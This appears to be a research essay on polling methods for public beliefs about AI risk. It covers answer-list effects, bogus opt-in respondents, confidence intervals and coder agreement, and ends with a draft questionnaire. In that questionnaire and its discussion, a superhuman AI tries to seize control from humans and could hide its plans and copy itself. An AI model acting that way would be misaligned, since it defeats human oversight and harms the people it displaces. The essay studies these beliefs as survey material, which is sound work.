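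A list of answers can suggest new ideas to people or remind them of ones they already had. Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted from a job, with and without a list of answers to choose from.

| What people most wanted from a job | Chose it from a list | Said something equivalent without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
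| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |

When people answered without a list, nearly 60% of their answers didn't fit any of the list's five choices. This suggests that lists of AI risks inflate the fears they include and hide others. But Kalton and Schuman also report signs that a well-designed list sometimes classifies people more accurately than their own words do. For example, a person may be seriously worried about losing control of AI but happen to think of job losses first.

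Experiments like these can show whether two wordings produce different answers, but not which answer is right, because nobody has an independent record of what people believe. Kalton and Schuman say that experienced analysts therefore trust percentages less than comparisons, such as how men's answers differ from women's. By that standard, Quinnipiac's finding that more people worry about human misuse than about autonomous AI is more reliable than any single percentage for how many people fear extinction.

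Comparisons can also depend on how the questions are asked. When Schuman and Presser let people say they had no opinion, the link between two opinions sometimes became stronger and sometimes weaker. To find out whether people who think resistance is hopeless also support prevention, a pollster should therefore test that link with more than one version of the questions.

### Careless and joking answers

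Some respondents don't try to answer truthfully. This is mostly a problem for opt-in panels, where people sign themselves up and get a small reward for each survey. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested 11,114 opt-in respondents with questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Mercer's team had invented. Overall, 18% failed at least one of the four tests.

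Many of these people simply say yes. In Mercer's survey, 7% answered yes to at least ten of fifteen other questions, many more than an honest person is likely to. Suppose 7% of a sample says yes to everything and the rest answer truthfully:

observed share = 0.07 + 0.93 × true share

An opinion that 60% of people hold would come out at 63%, a small error, but one that 2% hold would come out at 9%, more than four times the true figure. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll in which one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, and says that result is almost certainly wrong. In another opt-in survey, Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pollsters could easily get a similarly inflated figure for a rare belief about AI, especially among the young.

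People are also more likely to choose the answer listed first. Across thirteen questions, moving an answer to the top of the list made it 7 points more popular on average. Removing people who had failed Mercer's tests cut this effect to 3 points. A poll that always lists "humans would win" first could overstate confidence by several points.

Opt-in polls can still be useful. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* says they can give much the same results as random samples on what adults in general think. But their small percentages are less trustworthy. In YouGov's poll on the causes of human extinction, for example, 3% chose a zombie apocalypse. If about as many people picked robots or AI just as carelessly, the real figure for that answer would be nearer 13% than the reported 16%.

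### How much one quotation can show

A careless or joking answer matters most when it is the only one of its kind. The person who wrote "You can't hide" may have been serious, but a reader can't tell from one sentence.

Suppose 400 people took the survey and one of them gave that answer without being prompted. That is 0.25%, and sampling error alone leaves a wide range around it. The upper end of the 95% interval is the share *p* at which a sample of 400 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing one such answer or none:

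(1 − p)^400 + 400p(1 − p)^399 = 0.025

This gives an upper end of about 1.4%. The lower end is about 0.006%, the share at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding at least one such person. So between one person in 16,000 and one in 70 might volunteer the thought. By comparison, the 57% who ticked losing control of AI would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way in a sample of 400, not counting any bias in the panel.

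Even this interval is a little generous, because it assumes that someone decided to count such answers before reading them, but leogao read the answers first and then picked a favourite. Almost any set of 400 replies will contain something striking, so if this person hadn't taken part, leogao would probably have quoted someone else.

Nor does the 0.25% show how many people would *agree* that resistance is hopeless:

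share who volunteer a belief = share who hold it × share of holders who mention it

A result of 0.25% could occur if 40% of people held this belief and one in 160 of them mentioned it, or if only one person in 400 held it and all of them mentioned it. In this survey, people could tick "losing control of AI" on the list above the text box, and those who ticked it may have seen no need to type anything.

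### What free text adds

Free-text answers are much better than tick-box answers at showing how people think something would happen. A tick next to "losing control of AI" would not reveal that the respondent was picturing a robot that sees through walls. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) tested whether answers in people's own words reflect their important concerns and found that, on balance, they do.

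According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, between 3% and just over 50% of its panel skip open-ended questions, depending on the question. Willingness to answer also varies between demographic groups, so even when a sample is good, the people who answer may not be typical of it.

As Rethink Priorities warned, people may also come up with their reasons only when asked. A pollster can test this by removing the reason. Suppose someone says that AI is harmless because it has no body. If they still see no danger after imagining that the AI controls a million robots, their belief didn't depend much on the missing body.

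Researchers then have to sort the answers into themes, and two people may sort them differently. The usual check is for both to code the same answers separately and to calculate a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Mercer needed to separate relevant answers from nonsense. Two people coded 300 of the answers, and their agreement score was 0.85, on a scale where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they do no better than chance. Researchers generally consider 0.85 high.

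Simple percentage agreement can be misleading for rare themes. Suppose two coders each label 2% of answers as describing a hostile machine, and they agree on 98% of all answers. Each coder has still rejected half of the answers the other picked out. If they applied the label at random at the same rate, they would disagree on 3.92% of answers (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), so alpha is only 1 − 2/3.92, or about 0.49.

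Language models can do the sorting much faster, but someone has to check their labels against human ones. Mercer's team coded 1,200 answers by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o code the same ones. The model agreed with the human codes 89% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of correct labels that it finds, was 0.86. The team had used the model's mistakes on those same 1,200 answers to improve its instructions and didn't run a final test on fresh answers, so the model may have done slightly worse on the rest.

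When a theme is rare, a few false positives can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers describe a hostile machine. A model that finds 18 of them and wrongly adds 2% of the other 980 will report about 38, nearly twice the true number, even though it labelled almost 98% of the answers correctly. So researchers who want to know how many people picture a hostile machine should publish the accuracy for that theme separately and have people read every answer the model puts in it.

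### A better questionnaire

A pollster could avoid many of these problems by having every respondent read about the same machine and then asking a few questions about it. The wording below is a draft that would need testing on a small group first.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Description | "Some companies want to build AI that is better than any human at nearly all mental tasks, including science, business and military planning. Some experts think this will happen. Others think it won't." |
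| B | "How likely is it that someone will build AI like this in the next 50 years?" |
| H | "Suppose someone has built it. How likely is it that it would try to take control away from humans, without any person telling it to?" |
| Scenario, sudden version | "Now suppose it does try, all at once, over a few days." |
| Scenario, gradual version | "Now suppose it does try, little by little, over about 20 years." |
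| Free text | "What do you think would happen? Please describe what people would do and what the AI would do." |
| F | "Who would end up in control?" (five answers, from "almost certainly humans" to "almost certainly the AI") |
| Human enemy | "Now suppose a large, secret group of people tried to take control in the same way, without AI. Who would end up in control?" (five answers, from "almost certainly everyone else" to "almost certainly the group") |

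Each respondent would see only one of the two scenarios, chosen at random. The words "without any person telling it to" rule out cases where criminals or governments use AI as a weapon, which many people seem to have in mind when they answer questions about extinction. The question on F names both possible winners, so a habit of agreeing can't affect the answers. A random half of respondents should see the answer choices in reverse order.

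Respondents should also be able to say that they have no opinion or, separately, that they can't imagine the situation. People who don't accept the assumption could then choose the second option instead of "almost certainly humans". Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were, on a scale starting at "not at all confident (pure guess)". Asking the same question here would help identify opinions made up on the spot.

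The free-text question comes before the question on F so that the answer options can't suggest an ending and people aren't defending a choice they have already made. Writing about the scenario might itself change people's minds, so a random half of respondents should answer the two questions in the opposite order. If someone writes that people would switch the AI off, researchers could follow up by asking who would end up in control if the switch didn't work.

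A survey whose results will be compared with older polls should open with a general question about extinction. Kalton and Schuman report two studies in which asking a specific question first changed answers to a general one, but the order did not affect answers to the specific question.

The wording should be as plain as possible. In British research from the 1960s that Kalton and Schuman cite, interviewers asked 246 people what proportion of their evening viewing they spent on news programmes, and only one knew how to work out a proportion. For B and H, answers such as "unlikely (5 to 35 chances in 100)" would avoid technical terms and still give the pollster rough numbers. The answers for F could include similar ranges. Since the same people answer all three questions, the pollster could multiply B, H and F for each person rather than make the mistake of multiplying averages.

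Different results would support different readings:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Most people expect the AI to win but the human group to lose | They think resistance to superhuman AI in particular is hopeless |
| People are equally gloomy about both | They have little faith in governments or in other people, whatever the enemy |
| People expect the AI to win but rate B or H very low | They are calm because they don't expect the fight, not because they expect to win it |
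| People are more hopeful about the sudden version | They trust an emergency response, such as an off switch, but fear slow dependence |
| People are more hopeful about the gradual version | They think humans need time to notice the danger and organise |
| Many people can't imagine the situation | Low estimates in other polls may say little about resistance |

The free-text answers would help explain these results. Two people might both answer "almost certainly the AI", one because robots are strong and the other because a machine could hide its plans and copy itself, but only the second would be giving the specialists' reasons.

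With 1,000 people in each version, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 4 points between the sudden and gradual scenarios. A pollster should recruit them from randomly chosen addresses if possible. If the pollster uses an opt-in panel instead, a question or two like the one about the space station would be worth including.
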